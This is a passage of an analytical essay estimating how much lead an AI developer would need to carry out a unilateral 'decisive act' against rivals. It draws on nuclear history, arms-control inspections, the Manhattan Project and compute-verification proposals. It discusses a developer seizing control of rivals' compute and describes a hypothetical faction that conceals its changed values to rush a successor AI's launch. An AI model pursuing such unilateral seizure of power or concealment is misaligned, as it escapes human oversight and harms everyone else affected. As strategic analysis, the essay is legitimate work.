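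The United States' official policy was international control under the Baruch Plan of June 1946. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Each side would have had to trust the other after an agreement until enforcement worked, but neither was willing to. A United Nations commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

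Some Americans wanted to use force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The government never adopted such a policy. In April 1950, NSC-68, a government strategy review, rejected preventive war because it would probably not force a surrender and because many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

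The government also misjudged its lead. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test only five days after it happened, but by then it was too late to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

Historians disagree about which obstacle mattered most. David Alan Rosenberg, working from declassified records, stressed how few bombs and bombers there were. Marc Trachtenberg found that officials took preventive war more seriously than people later remembered, particularly after 1949, and that military weakness helped hold them back. George Quester offered several overlapping explanations for why the monopoly went unused, including moral objections and doubt that the bombs would be enough.

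The weakness of the weapon seems enough to explain the first three years, although a more determined government could have shortened them. A longer lead would have helped only if the United States had used it to prepare for enforcement. Keeping the Soviet Union from trying again would probably have meant occupying it or inspecting factories across the largest country in the world, and the army the United States kept after 1947 was too small to do either.

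### From agreement to working inspections

Arms control shows how long it takes to set up inspections once a government has accepted them.

| Regime | Accepted | Inspections working | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | August 1988 | 9 months |
| Iraq after the Gulf War | April 1991 | October 1994 | 42 months |
| Iran nuclear agreement | July 2015 | January 2016 | 6 months |

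The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It came into force six months after the two leaders signed it. Inspectors started visiting the declared sites a month later and had checked them all by the end of August 1988. Destroying the 2,692 missiles took until May 1991.

Iran's six months understate the time needed, because international inspectors had worked there for years and an interim agreement had been in operation since January 2014. Negotiations also took time. The INF talks began in 1981, and *The Scramble*, an essay on how governments might improvise an AI deal in a crisis, notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.

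Iraq is the closest parallel to a decisive act, because the winners of a war imposed weapons inspections on the loser. The first inspectors arrived about six weeks after the ceasefire terms were set. Iraq hid equipment from them, and in June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph a convoy carrying some of it. Iraq did not accept long-term monitoring until November 1993, and the United Nations reported the monitoring system provisionally operational in October 1994, 42 months after the ceasefire terms. The system had still missed Iraq's biological weapons programme, which Iraq denied until 1995. Setting it up took this long even though Iraq was under sanctions and had just lost a war.

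### Finding the chips

For AI, inspectors would look first for chips. The most detailed timetable is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 had used. The team thinks governments could locate large sites in days or weeks, because intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are.

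Smaller groups of chips are harder to find but take longer to do anything forbidden. The draft measures them in H100s, an Nvidia chip. On its assumptions about speed, the time to reach the limit is

days = 11,700 / number of H100s.

| Size of cluster | Target for registering it | Time it would need to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
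| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each target falls just before a cluster of that size could break the rule. This schedule comes from an appendix. The treaty text is stricter and gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that moving the chips could take longer if somebody has to build space for them.

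These targets count from the treaty's entry into force, by which time governments would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100s, training inspectors and preparing buildings. Most of the search methods depend on powers that only governments have, such as compulsory reporting and police searches, so a company acting alone would need a government's help or would have to find substitutes. It also could not rely on sales records to find every chip, because smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

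The AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow down, uses similar methods. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, gives the project's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. According to a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional Research for Plan A*, China could secretly obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The middle estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

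That many chips could reach MIRI's limit in about 11 minutes. The two estimates are compatible because dangerous AI may require vastly more computation than the limit allows, and because Plan A also slows research into better methods. But a decisive act would probably get less than a decade. One of the plan's authors says in the same discussion that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts well into the period when AI is rapidly improving AI. A developer able to attempt a decisive act would already be in that period, with rivals perhaps months behind. If a rival has already trained a dangerous system, enforcement must also stop it from running that system, and running a system takes far fewer chips than training it.

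### Monitoring what the chips do

After inspectors find a data centre, they have to learn what happens inside it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), physical inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise says that people can verify the amount and allocation of computing power, or will soon be able to. Distinguishing permitted work from forbidden work without a permanent inspector is much harder.

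Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand tampering by a capable government, although weaker versions might be ready in months. They think fitting the features to existing chips would take another one to two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. The total would be three to seven years. Plan A uses monitoring equipment installed in data centres. This equipment would take one to two years to get ready, according to *Introducing Plan A*.

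Verification equipment was at an early stage in mid-2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot system, which runs on one rack of Nvidia chips, and a second firm's tests on a few racks inside a research cluster. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic open questions, including whether manufacturers could make enough of the hardware in time. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, although the project's own assessment describes core parts of the work as not started or not on track.

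*The Scramble* proposes starting with the spies, satellites, inspectors and export records that governments already have, without waiting for better verification tools. A rough interim deal would then allow time to develop those tools. The essay's model is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days. The essay estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on verifying frontier AI, and that a crisis could multiply that number by a hundred or a thousand.

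This seems the right approach for the required lead, which only has to last until the first adequate system works. The developer could also simplify the problem by insisting that rivals' data centres stay switched off. An inspector can check that a building is drawing no power without knowing anything about AI. But a shutdown would also end every useful service those data centres provide, which would make other governments much less willing to cooperate.

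### Enforcement has to last

Continuing enforcement doesn't add to the required lead, but it may quickly become harder. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, inspectors who began by looking for clusters of 16 H100s would have to look for clusters of five after one year, clusters of two after two years, and single chips after three. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research, which its drafters think is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

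Past regimes have lasted very different lengths of time. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. Inspectors left Iraq after less than eight years. The United States abandoned the Iran agreement in 2018, less than three years after joining it, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Friedman's objection to Plan A applies here too, because monitoring can reveal whether a country is keeping to an agreement but does not give it a reason to stay.

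Noticing a violation doesn't guarantee a response either. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. In 2019, having failed to persuade Russia to give up the missile, the United States left the treaty.

*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, puts the chance that the deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years at about 50%. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 7% a year, and the deal has a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30 years. It also puts the risk from a covert project at about 20%. A collapse could leave the world worse off than before. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that computing power built up during the deal could make a renewed race much faster. To address this, Plan A would put each country's data centres close to the other's territory,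 where they would be easy to destroy.

A developer that imposed its own terms would not depend on a rival's consent in the same way. It would still have to keep the enforcement system trustworthy and under the control of the right people for as long as the danger lasted.

### Pressure inside the winning project

Stopping every rival might not give the winners much more time, because they may have other reasons to hurry. In one version of this argument, the members of a project enhance their own minds, one generation after another. They use a limited AI to remove every outside threat and make digital copies of themselves, so that they can spend as long as they like designing a more powerful successor. A majority can vote to launch the successor, and can also take away any member's vote.

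The newest generation then discovers that the latest enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they will probably exclude it from the decision. So it has a strong reason to persuade them to launch the successor at once, with a goal they already find acceptable. If that goal has a flaw nobody has found, the successor could be disastrous even though it does exactly what its designers intended.

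Such flaws can stay hidden for a long time. One published proposal would have combined the wishes of everybody on Earth into a single goal for an AI. Years passed before anyone noticed that it gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

Ordinary politics could create the same pressure. Suppose a launch needs two-thirds of the vote, 70% of voters favour a particular goal, and their share falls by one percentage point a year. Supporters then have a little over three years to launch with that goal before they lose the required majority, even if the rest of the world would let them wait longer.

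One reader replied that an action must gain ample time to count as a pivotal act. The argument's author answered that MIRI's own example of fifty fast-running researchers counts as one, even though the researchers might fail. This settles how to use the term, but a project can still waste the time it gains.

A more substantial reply is that the argument shows that a rush could happen, not that it is likely. Its author accepts this, and uses the scenario to refute the claim that there will certainly be time for more analysis later. A project could also agree beforehand on a minimum waiting period, but that would help only if no faction could repeal the rule. This is hard to guarantee when the project controls the most powerful system in the world.

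How the winners use their time may also matter more than how many years they have. *Five Counterintuitive Insights*, by the Plan A author, argues that a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce the risk more than a badly run ten-year one, because capable AIs could do much safety research in that time. The author gives a 95% chance of a great future after ten well-managed years, 50% after ten years of crude limits on computing, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that even a few years would be valuable if used well. They also support the worry about internal pressure, since a divided project is unlikely to manage its time well.

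None of this changes the required lead. It reduces the benefit of meeting it, and an analyst should record it as a separate risk.

### Values for the estimate

The values below are judgements, counted from the start of the act.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the act | 1 week | 1 month | 6 months |
| Then reach working enforcement | 3 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| **Both** | **about 3 months** | **13 months** | **48 months** |

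The times for the act itself are assumptions, since nobody has done anything comparable. The low value for enforcement is close to MIRI's 100-day target. Enforcing the result that quickly requires months of preparation before the act and a government willing to use its powers. The middle value is the short end of the one to two years that *Introducing Plan A* allows for monitoring equipment, and slightly longer than the INF Treaty took with two willing governments. The high value is how long enforcement took in Iraq.

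A developer that completed more of the preparation beforehand would need less time after the act. It would still have to search for whatever the act missed, and a rival with 10,000 hidden chips could do a great deal in three months. These values also leave out the time needed to decide whether to go ahead, and two months is a reasonable assumption for that.

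## Running stages at once: what the Manhattan Project did

With existing factories, the middle values for the five stages add up to 51 months if each stage waits for the one before it. To finish sooner, a developer has to speed up the stages or run some of them at the same time. The best-known attempt to run nearly everything at once is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to *Project Management in Extreme Situations*, the project mobilised 130,000 people at its peak and took just under three years. People often cite it as an example of what a determined organisation can do, but few have studied how its leaders managed it.

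The Manhattan Project saved time in two ways. One was a parallel-path strategy, in which teams pursue different solutions to one problem because nobody knows which will work. The project paid for several ways of producing the material for a bomb. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969), which studied such strategies in real projects and in a computer simulation, uses the term for cases in which success with any one solution would be enough.

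The other was overlap, which means starting a task before the task it depends on has finished. Engineers designed factories while scientists were still doing the research, and builders started construction before the designs were complete.

Pursuing several methods in parallel protects a project if one of them fails or turns out to be slow, but the project has to pay for methods it may never use. Overlap removes the wait between tasks, but the project has to redo work when later findings show that it built the wrong thing.

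### 1942: committing before the research was done

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium comes from nuclear reactors, and in early 1942 nobody had built one that worked. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes a May 1942 letter from James Conant to Vannevar Bush, two leaders of the government's wartime research. Conant wrote that all the production methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could make one slower than another by six months or a year. He warned that anyone who dropped some of them "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

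The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, counts four methods at this point, three for uranium and one for plutonium. (Conant counted five, presumably because he treated two kinds of reactor separately.) On 23 May a committee recommended building small pilot plants for all four as fast as possible, and planning for full production.

General Leslie Groves took charge in September. On 5 October he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material each bomb would need. He expected them to say within 25 or 50%, but they said within a factor of ten. If their estimate was 100 pounds, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves still gave the Chicago laboratory a week to choose a reactor design. He thought even a wrong decision was better than none, and that the laboratory should pursue several designs if no single one stood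 out.

On 12 November the project's governing committee cancelled one of the uranium methods, a centrifuge whose parts kept failing. It sent the other three methods straight to full-scale production, without pilot plants. On 1 December Groves told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works, one day before the world's first self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

Two weeks later, the committee gave its forecast in Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). It saw an extremely small chance of producing about one bomb a month before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. It expected the programme to cost about $400 million. In June, officials had hoped to narrow the four methods to one or two within six months, but the committee thought it unsafe to pursue fewer than three.

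### Building factories without pilot plants

Builders broke ground for the electromagnetic plant, one of the two remaining uranium projects, on 18 February 1943. Engineers settled its design only a month later and soon could not produce drawings fast enough to keep up with construction. The plant's magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

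That autumn, the full-scale plant developed faults that a pilot plant might have revealed. Tanks leaked, welds failed, and the magnets' coils shorted out. Groves shut down the first production unit on 15 December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

DuPont did build a trial reactor for the plutonium works, but it came too late to guide much of the design. It started up on 4 November 1943, ten weeks after builders broke ground for the first full-scale reactor at Hanford in Washington State. It also used air for cooling, while the Hanford reactors used water. Smyth's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, compares this to designing the generators of the Grand Coulee dam from experience with a far smaller generator of quite a different type.

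DuPont also left room for error by giving the Hanford reactors many more fuel tubes than the calculations required, although some scientists complained that this was too cautious. When the first reactor started in September 1944, an unexpected by-product kept shutting it down. The operators solved the problem by using the extra tubes to run the reactor at higher power. Without those tubes, DuPont would presumably have had to rebuild the reactor or redesign the next one.

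### The crisis of 1944

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, directed by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer since spring 1943, was responsible for designing and building the bombs. Most of its staff worked on the "gun" design, which they expected to suit both uranium and plutonium, while a small group worked on the "implosion" design as a backup.

In April 1944 the first plutonium from the trial reactor reached Los Alamos. Tests over the next three months showed that the gun design would never work with plutonium, which left the project with no bomb design for it. The gun design would still work with uranium, but neither uranium plant was producing what the project needed.

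On 17 July the leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. The measurements were new and might have been wrong, so Oppenheimer arranged to keep the necessary people and equipment for another month in case the laboratory had to restart it. Within two weeks he had reorganised the laboratory around implosion. He could move this quickly partly because the backup group had been working for more than a year and the uranium gun now needed only engineering.

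For uranium, the project turned to thermal diffusion, a method that Bush and Conant had passed over in 1942 but the Navy had continued to develop on its own. Oppenheimer suggested that a thermal-diffusion plant could do the first, easiest part of the separation and feed its product to the other plants. Groves approved the plant in late June 1944. According to the Nuclear Museum, 21 firms turned the job down before H. K. Ferguson, a Cleveland engineering company, took it. Ferguson had 90 days to build 2,142 separation columns, about 21 times as many as the Navy's plant had. It broke ground on 6 July, according to the K-25 Atomic History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*.

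The plant took longer than those 90 days to build. Its first columns were running that autumn, but the Department of Energy's history describes it as only almost complete in the winter of 1944–45. By April 1945 the managers had confirmed that the best arrangement was for thermal diffusion to feed the gaseous-diffusion plant, which then fed the electromagnetic plant.

Los Alamos froze the implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July. The uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and the plutonium bomb struck Nagasaki three days later.

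### How much each extra path adds

Economists at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, developed a theory of parallel paths in the 1950s, using the atomic bomb as an example. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that the strategy is most useful when a project needs a large technical advance, nobody knows which option is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. He also thought it suited projects with no time to try the options one after another. A project with plenty of time would do better to start with more basic research.

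Suppose each path has the same chance *p* of success, and that one path's result doesn't affect another's. All *n* paths fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Nelson applied this to a fighter aircraft, in an example that Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which would take another 20 months and $50 million to finish. A poor design would take another 50 months and $100 million. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one and a poor design otherwise. With two prototypes, the expected time is

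20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8 months.

| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Gain from the last prototype | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 points | $90 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | 64% | 24 points | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | 14 points | $91 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | 87% | 9 points | $96 million | 43.9 months |
| 5 | 92% | 5 points | $104 million | 42.3 months |

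A second prototype saves seven months and lowers the expected cost, because finishing a poor design is so expensive. A fifth saves only a month and a half and costs about $7 million. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are the best choice. Lenfle cites RAND's broader conclusion that trials beyond the first three or four add little.

That rule of thumb fails when each path is unlikely to succeed. If each has a 10% chance, five paths give a 41% chance that at least one succeeds, and a project needs 22 to reach 90%. Scherer likewise finds that more paths are worth supporting when each is less likely to succeed, provided that success would be valuable enough.

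Trying the options one at a time is cheaper but slower. Scherer calculates that building up to three prototypes in turn would cost $80 million on average and take 66 months. Building all three at once would cost $10 million more but save 19 months, and a project racing against a rival would probably pay the extra money.

However, adding prototypes cannot reduce the expected time below 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and then 20 months of development. To finish sooner, the Air Force would have to overlap the two stages by starting full development before it had the test results.

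The formula also exaggerates the benefit when the paths depend on the same assumption. Suppose every path relies on a theory that has a 50% chance of being right, and each path has an 80% chance of success if the theory is right. One path still has a 40% chance of success, but two together have only a 48% chance, and adding more paths can never raise it above 50%.

All the uranium methods, for example, depended on uranium-235 being explosive, which Bush's report rated at least 95% likely. Plutonium was a useful backup because its difficulties were different. Scientists knew uranium-235 fairly well but found it hard to separate. Plutonium was easier to separate, but they knew almost nothing about it.

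### Combining the paths instead of racing them

In the formula, each path either succeeds or fails, and by that standard both of the uranium methods in use in mid-1944 were failing. Lenfle points out that the project's leaders rescued them by no longer treating the methods as competitors. They added a third method and joined all three into a sequence. At Los Alamos, they moved people from the gun design to implosion. Earlier writers on parallel paths had mostly assumed that managers start with a fixed list of options and pick the best one.

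A project can combine paths only if their results fit together. All the uranium plants made the same product at different levels of purity, so one plant's output could feed another. Lenfle thinks this required no change to the production processes, but the Department of Energy's history describes extensive redesign and retooling so that the electromagnetic plant could use material from the gaseous-diffusion plant. The uranium and plutonium programmes could not be combined, so the leaders pursued both to the end.

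Someone also has to know enough about every path to see how the paths might fit together. Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few people who did. At Los Alamos, where jobs could change overnight, a weekly meeting kept the scientific staff informed about one another's work.

*Lost Roots* (Lenfle and Loch) contrasts this approach with modern project management, in which managers define the goal at the outset and then work through phases, with a decision at the end of each. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) describes even Polaris, the missile programme that produced PERT, as focused on controlling the design process, while the Manhattan Project explored several solutions at once. A critical path network drawn in 1942 would have left out the thermal-diffusion plant and treated implosion as a minor task that could run late without delaying the project.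 The network is still useful in a project like this, but somebody has to redraw it whenever a path fails or a new one appears.

### What the methods saved and cost

The project took 32 months from the decision to skip the pilot plants, in November 1942, to the test in July 1945. Its dates allow a rough estimate of how long it would have taken with less overlap between stages.

If DuPont had waited to break ground at Hanford until April 1944, when the trial reactor's plutonium reached Los Alamos, it would have started about seven months later. Los Alamos took almost two years to reach a final implosion design. If it had waited for Hanford's first plutonium, which arrived in February 1945, it would have started about 23 months later than it did. With both delays, the total would have been

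32 + 7 + 23 = 62 months.

By this estimate, overlapping the stages roughly halved the time. That probably overstates the effect, since few managers would have kept the bomb designers waiting for so long, and a slower project would have had less rework. Lenfle also thinks the bomb would have taken years longer without the pressure of war, because the leaders would probably have done more basic research first.

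In hindsight, having two materials saved much less time. The plutonium test brought the first explosion forward by only three weeks, because the uranium bomb would have been ready in early August anyway. The second material also gave the United States more bombs. Nobody could have known how little time it would save in 1942, or even in July 1944, when work on both materials was in serious trouble. The extra methods of enriching uranium made a bigger difference. Lenfle thinks combining them very probably saved the uranium bomb.

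By the end of the war, the project had spent about $2.2 billion, five and a half times the December 1942 forecast. The gaseous-diffusion plant alone cost $500 million, compared with an early estimate of $150 million. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site of the uranium plants, was using one-seventh of the electricity generated in the country. According to the National Park Service (2025), the thermal-diffusion plant closed in September 1945, less than a year after its first column started, because it cost too much to run.

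The time forecast was far more accurate. The committee had forecast a good chance of regular production by the end of June 1945, and the first test took place 16 days later. The leaders kept close to that date by letting the cost rise. Groves had told the project that if one method was good and another merely promising, it should build both, because time mattered more than money.

### Why another project might not match it

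Few organisations could spend on that scale. The project had the president's full support and first claim on scarce materials and skilled people. Bush warned in his report that without the highest priority, delays might mean it was not worth continuing as part of the war effort. A project with a fixed number of experts has to divide them among its paths. If sharing one team makes each of two paths take twice as long, running them together is no faster than trying one after the other.

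Lenfle argues that the wartime setting does not limit his findings, because plentiful resources let the managers try a wide range of strategies. That argument is reasonable for his lesson about combining paths, but we shouldn't expect a project with fewer resources to move as fast.

The project's leaders could also test the implosion design in full before anyone relied on it, though Groves agreed to the test reluctantly because of the cost. They used the uranium bomb without a full test, but its design drew on years of experience with guns, and the engineers were confident it would work. A developer planning a decisive act would have no full rehearsal and would be relying on unfamiliar technology.

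People study the Manhattan Project because it succeeded. Germany had begun similar work in 1939, and Bush reported that it might be six months or a year ahead, but it never came close to building a bomb. The American project could easily have missed its target date. DuPont said in late 1942 that there was a low chance it could mass-produce plutonium by 1945, and in the summer of 1944 implosion still looked unlikely to work.

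The Manhattan Project shows that this much overlap can work, but we can't tell from one success how often it does. The US Army took a similar risk at the Mesquite shell plant and did not succeed.

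## Deciding which stages of an AI-enabled act can overlap

Groves could order factories before the scientists had finished their research because a wrong guess would waste money and require some months of rework. A developer planning a decisive act could take some similar gambles, but others might be fatal. Which gambles are acceptable depends on what the later stage needs from the earlier one.

One stage may have to wait for another because it needs information the other produces. Verification needs the finished system, for example, and a factory needs a design. The developer can start early on a guess and redo the work if the guess is wrong. A stage may also have to wait because both need the same resources, as when alignment researchers share chips and staff with the people making the system more capable. The developer can often solve that problem by spending more, though suppliers still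 need time to deliver chips.

A stage may also need permission to start. For example, nobody should execute the act before the system has passed verification, and neither money nor a good guess can replace that result. The developer can speed up the decision only by settling beforehand who will make it and what evidence they will accept.

| Stages | Can the later one start early? | What it needs from the earlier one | What is lost if the earlier one fails |
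|---|---|---|---|
| Align, verify | Partly, by trying out tests on earlier versions | Information: the finished system | Test results that may not apply to the next version |
| Align, build | Yes, if people can design the equipment | Resources: shared chips and engineers | Money spent on equipment nobody can safely use |
| Align, execute | No | Permission, by way of verification | Possibly everything |
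| Align, enforce | Preparations can | Information, if monitoring tools run on the system | The monitoring tools |
| Verify, build | Yes, for designs that people can check | Information: whether to trust the system's designs | Equipment that may have hidden faults |
| Verify, execute | No | Permission | Possibly everything |
| Verify, enforce | Preparations can | Permission, if the system will run the monitoring | Monitoring that nobody can trust |
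| Build, execute | Only if the act works in stages | Resources: enough working machines | Surprise, and perhaps the whole act |
| Build, enforce | Preparations can | Resources: sensors, factories and staff | Time, while inspectors wait for equipment |
| Execute, enforce | Preparations can, and inspections wherever the act is complete | Information: what the act missed | The cost of the preparations |

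Building equipment while the AI system is still being verified is probably the most tempting overlap, because a capable system could do much of the design work. But if the system then failed verification, engineers would have to check or redo everything it had designed, though equipment designed by people would still be usable.

Alignment, the last round of tests and execution have to happen one after another, however much the developer overlaps the other stages. With the middle values from the earlier sections, building during alignment and verification reduces the required lead from 51 months to 33.

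### When an early start pays

Suppose a developer starts a stage *x* months early, and with probability *p* this causes *r* months of rework. Then

average saving = *x* − *pr*,

so the early start pays on average only if *p* is below *x*/*r*.

If *x* is three months, *r* is six months and *p* is 0.3, the average saving is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 months. The project has a 70% chance of ending three months sooner than it would have without overlap, and a 30% chance of ending three months later.

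Whether a developer should take that gamble depends on when its rival would catch up. If the developer would otherwise finish two months too late, the gamble raises its chance of finishing in time from zero to 70%. If it would otherwise finish a month before the rival catches up, the gamble lowers that chance from 100% to 70%. So a developer with time to spare should turn down some gambles that look good on average.

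In the five-task network, starting verification early would save nothing, because it is not on the critical path.

*A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* rejects the common advice to overlap tasks as much as possible. Its model, illustrated with pagers and car doors, bases the amount of overlap on how quickly the earlier task's results settle and how much a late change disrupts the later task. Work on buildings and power supplies can start before the equipment plan is final, because they suit many kinds of equipment and a late change causes little rework. Early alignment results are a poor basis for starting the next stage, because one failed test near the end can overturn months of results.

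A longer overlap is also riskier, because the developer knows less when the later stage starts. Suppose each extra month of overlap adds ten percentage points to the chance of rework and two months to the length of the rework.

| Months started early | Chance of rework | Length of rework | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 months | 0.8 months |
| 2 | 20% | 4 months | 1.2 months |
| 3 | 30% | 6 months | 1.2 months |
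| 4 | 40% | 8 months | 0.8 months |
| 5 | 50% | 10 months | 0 |
| 6 | 60% | 12 months | −1.2 months |

The developer should start two or three months early here, and two months is the safer choice because the rework would be shorter.

Even *x* may be smaller than it looks. *Simulation-Based Approximation of the Gain from Applying Overlapping Activities* (Salhab, Lindhard and Hamzeh, 2024) simulated two construction tasks of ten days each. Overlapping them by 90% should save nine days, but variation in the tasks' lengths removed about a third of that gain on average. The paper also cites a finding that construction schedules cannot on average shrink by more than 25%, much less than the rough halving that the Manhattan Project's dates suggest.

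### What happened when the Pentagon built before testing

American defence officials call overlap between stages "concurrency". GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) describes a highly concurrent programme. In 2002 the president ordered a first set of missile defences by 2004, so the Missile Defense Agency developed, tested and produced interceptors at the same time. It delivered the first interceptor in 2004, two years before the first successful interception.

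The agency then did the same with an improved version. It had received 12 of these interceptors by the time it halted deliveries in 2011, although both flight tests had failed. A programme official expected refitting the remaining ten to cost about $18 million each. The cost of the flight tests needed to confirm the design rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. The agency had intended the new version to be ready in fiscal year 2009, but in 2012 GAO thought that commanders could not judge its readiness until 2013 at the earliest.

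GAO's Chaplain told Congress in *Missile Defense* (2020) that the agency later tried to overlap less, but went back to the practice when it was short of time. At a missile defence site in Poland, it cut key phases from 16.5 months to 6.5 to make up for construction delays, but the site was still expected to be at least four years late. After North Korea's missiles improved, the agency also sped up work on a new kill vehicle, the part of an interceptor that hits the warhead. It overlapped development with production and dropped some flight tests, and the Pentagon later cancelled the project. Overlap was not the only cause, because design faults that experts had raised concerns about early on were a key reason for the cancellation.

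The F-35 fighter programme overlapped testing and production on a larger scale. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*, the Pentagon planned to finish initial operational testing in 2013, by which time it would have produced 424 aircraft for more than $49 billion. In 2022 that testing was still incomplete, but the Pentagon was going ahead with purchases of up to 152 aircraft a year, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022).

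A later upgrade to the F-35 had similar trouble. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that new aircraft were going straight into storage during tests of the upgrade, and blamed concurrency for the delay. The Pentagon refused new F-35s for a year, then began accepting them with cut-down software in July 2024, according to Defense One (2025). Officials expected the first combat-capable jets in 2026, three years late.

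The Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six frigates before completing their basic and functional design, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The Navy stopped work on four of them in November 2025.

The best counter-evidence comes from an older Congressional Budget Office study, *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), which compared 14 weapons from the 1970s. It measured overlap by how much operational testing each programme planned to do after production began. The four programmes with the most overlap took an average of 49% longer than planned, compared with 59% for the five with the least. Overlap explained only a couple of per cent of the variation in delays and about 14% of the variation in cost growth. The study also lists successes with overlap, including the Polaris, Minuteman and Pershing I missiles.

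These figures may even understate the time that overlap saves, because they compare each programme with its own plan. If one programme plans to take four years and another six, and both run 50% late, the first still finishes three years sooner. But all 14 weapons reached the armed forces, so the sample leaves out complete failures such as the Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun, which also went into production before testing was complete. The Army bought 146 of them before the programme ended in 1985. GAO's cases probably overrepresent troubled programmes, since auditors write most about those. We can't tell from either source how often overlap saves time, but GAO's cases show how expensive the rework can be.

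GAO also found that early production creates pressure to keep producing after tests reveal a problem. A developer with half-finished factories and a rival close behind would feel similar pressure to declare its system verified. Its testers should therefore not report to the people in charge of construction.

Some overlap is reasonable. GAO accepts ordering materials with long delivery times before the decision to produce, if most development tests are complete and the design works. Leading companies often overlap design, testing and production, but they test continuously and hold back most of the money until they have a design that works. According to GAO, they also reconsider each product at least every six months. A developer with a nine-month lead would have to do this far more often.

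### Work done before the clock starts

A developer can avoid some of these gambles by finishing work before day zero. It could obtain legal authority, prepare factories, help governments negotiate inspection agreements and do as much alignment research as possible. The table starts from the 33-month overlapped schedule and adds one kind of preparation at a time.

| Finished before day zero | Required lead |
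|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 months |
| All the building | 31 months |
| Also inspection agreements and trained inspectors, so that enforcement takes 3 months instead of 12 | 22 months |
| Also most alignment research, so that alignment takes 2 months instead of 12 | 12 months |

Building early saves only two months on its own, because alignment and verification take almost as long as building. It would save 12 months if the developer had already made the other preparations. An analyst should therefore assess preparations together.

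This saves more than any overlap in the earlier table, but other people can see the preparations. Satellites can photograph factories, legislatures debate new powers in public, and an inspection agreement needs the other side's signature. Secrecy would slow the work by limiting which suppliers and experts could help. Rivals who guessed the purpose might race harder, as Critch warned, or try to stop the project.

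A preparation is worth making only if it reduces the lead a developer needs by more than it reduces the lead the developer has. If building factories early saved nine months but alarmed a rival into closing the gap by four, the developer would still be five months better off. If the factories provoked an attack, the developer would have been better off not building them early.

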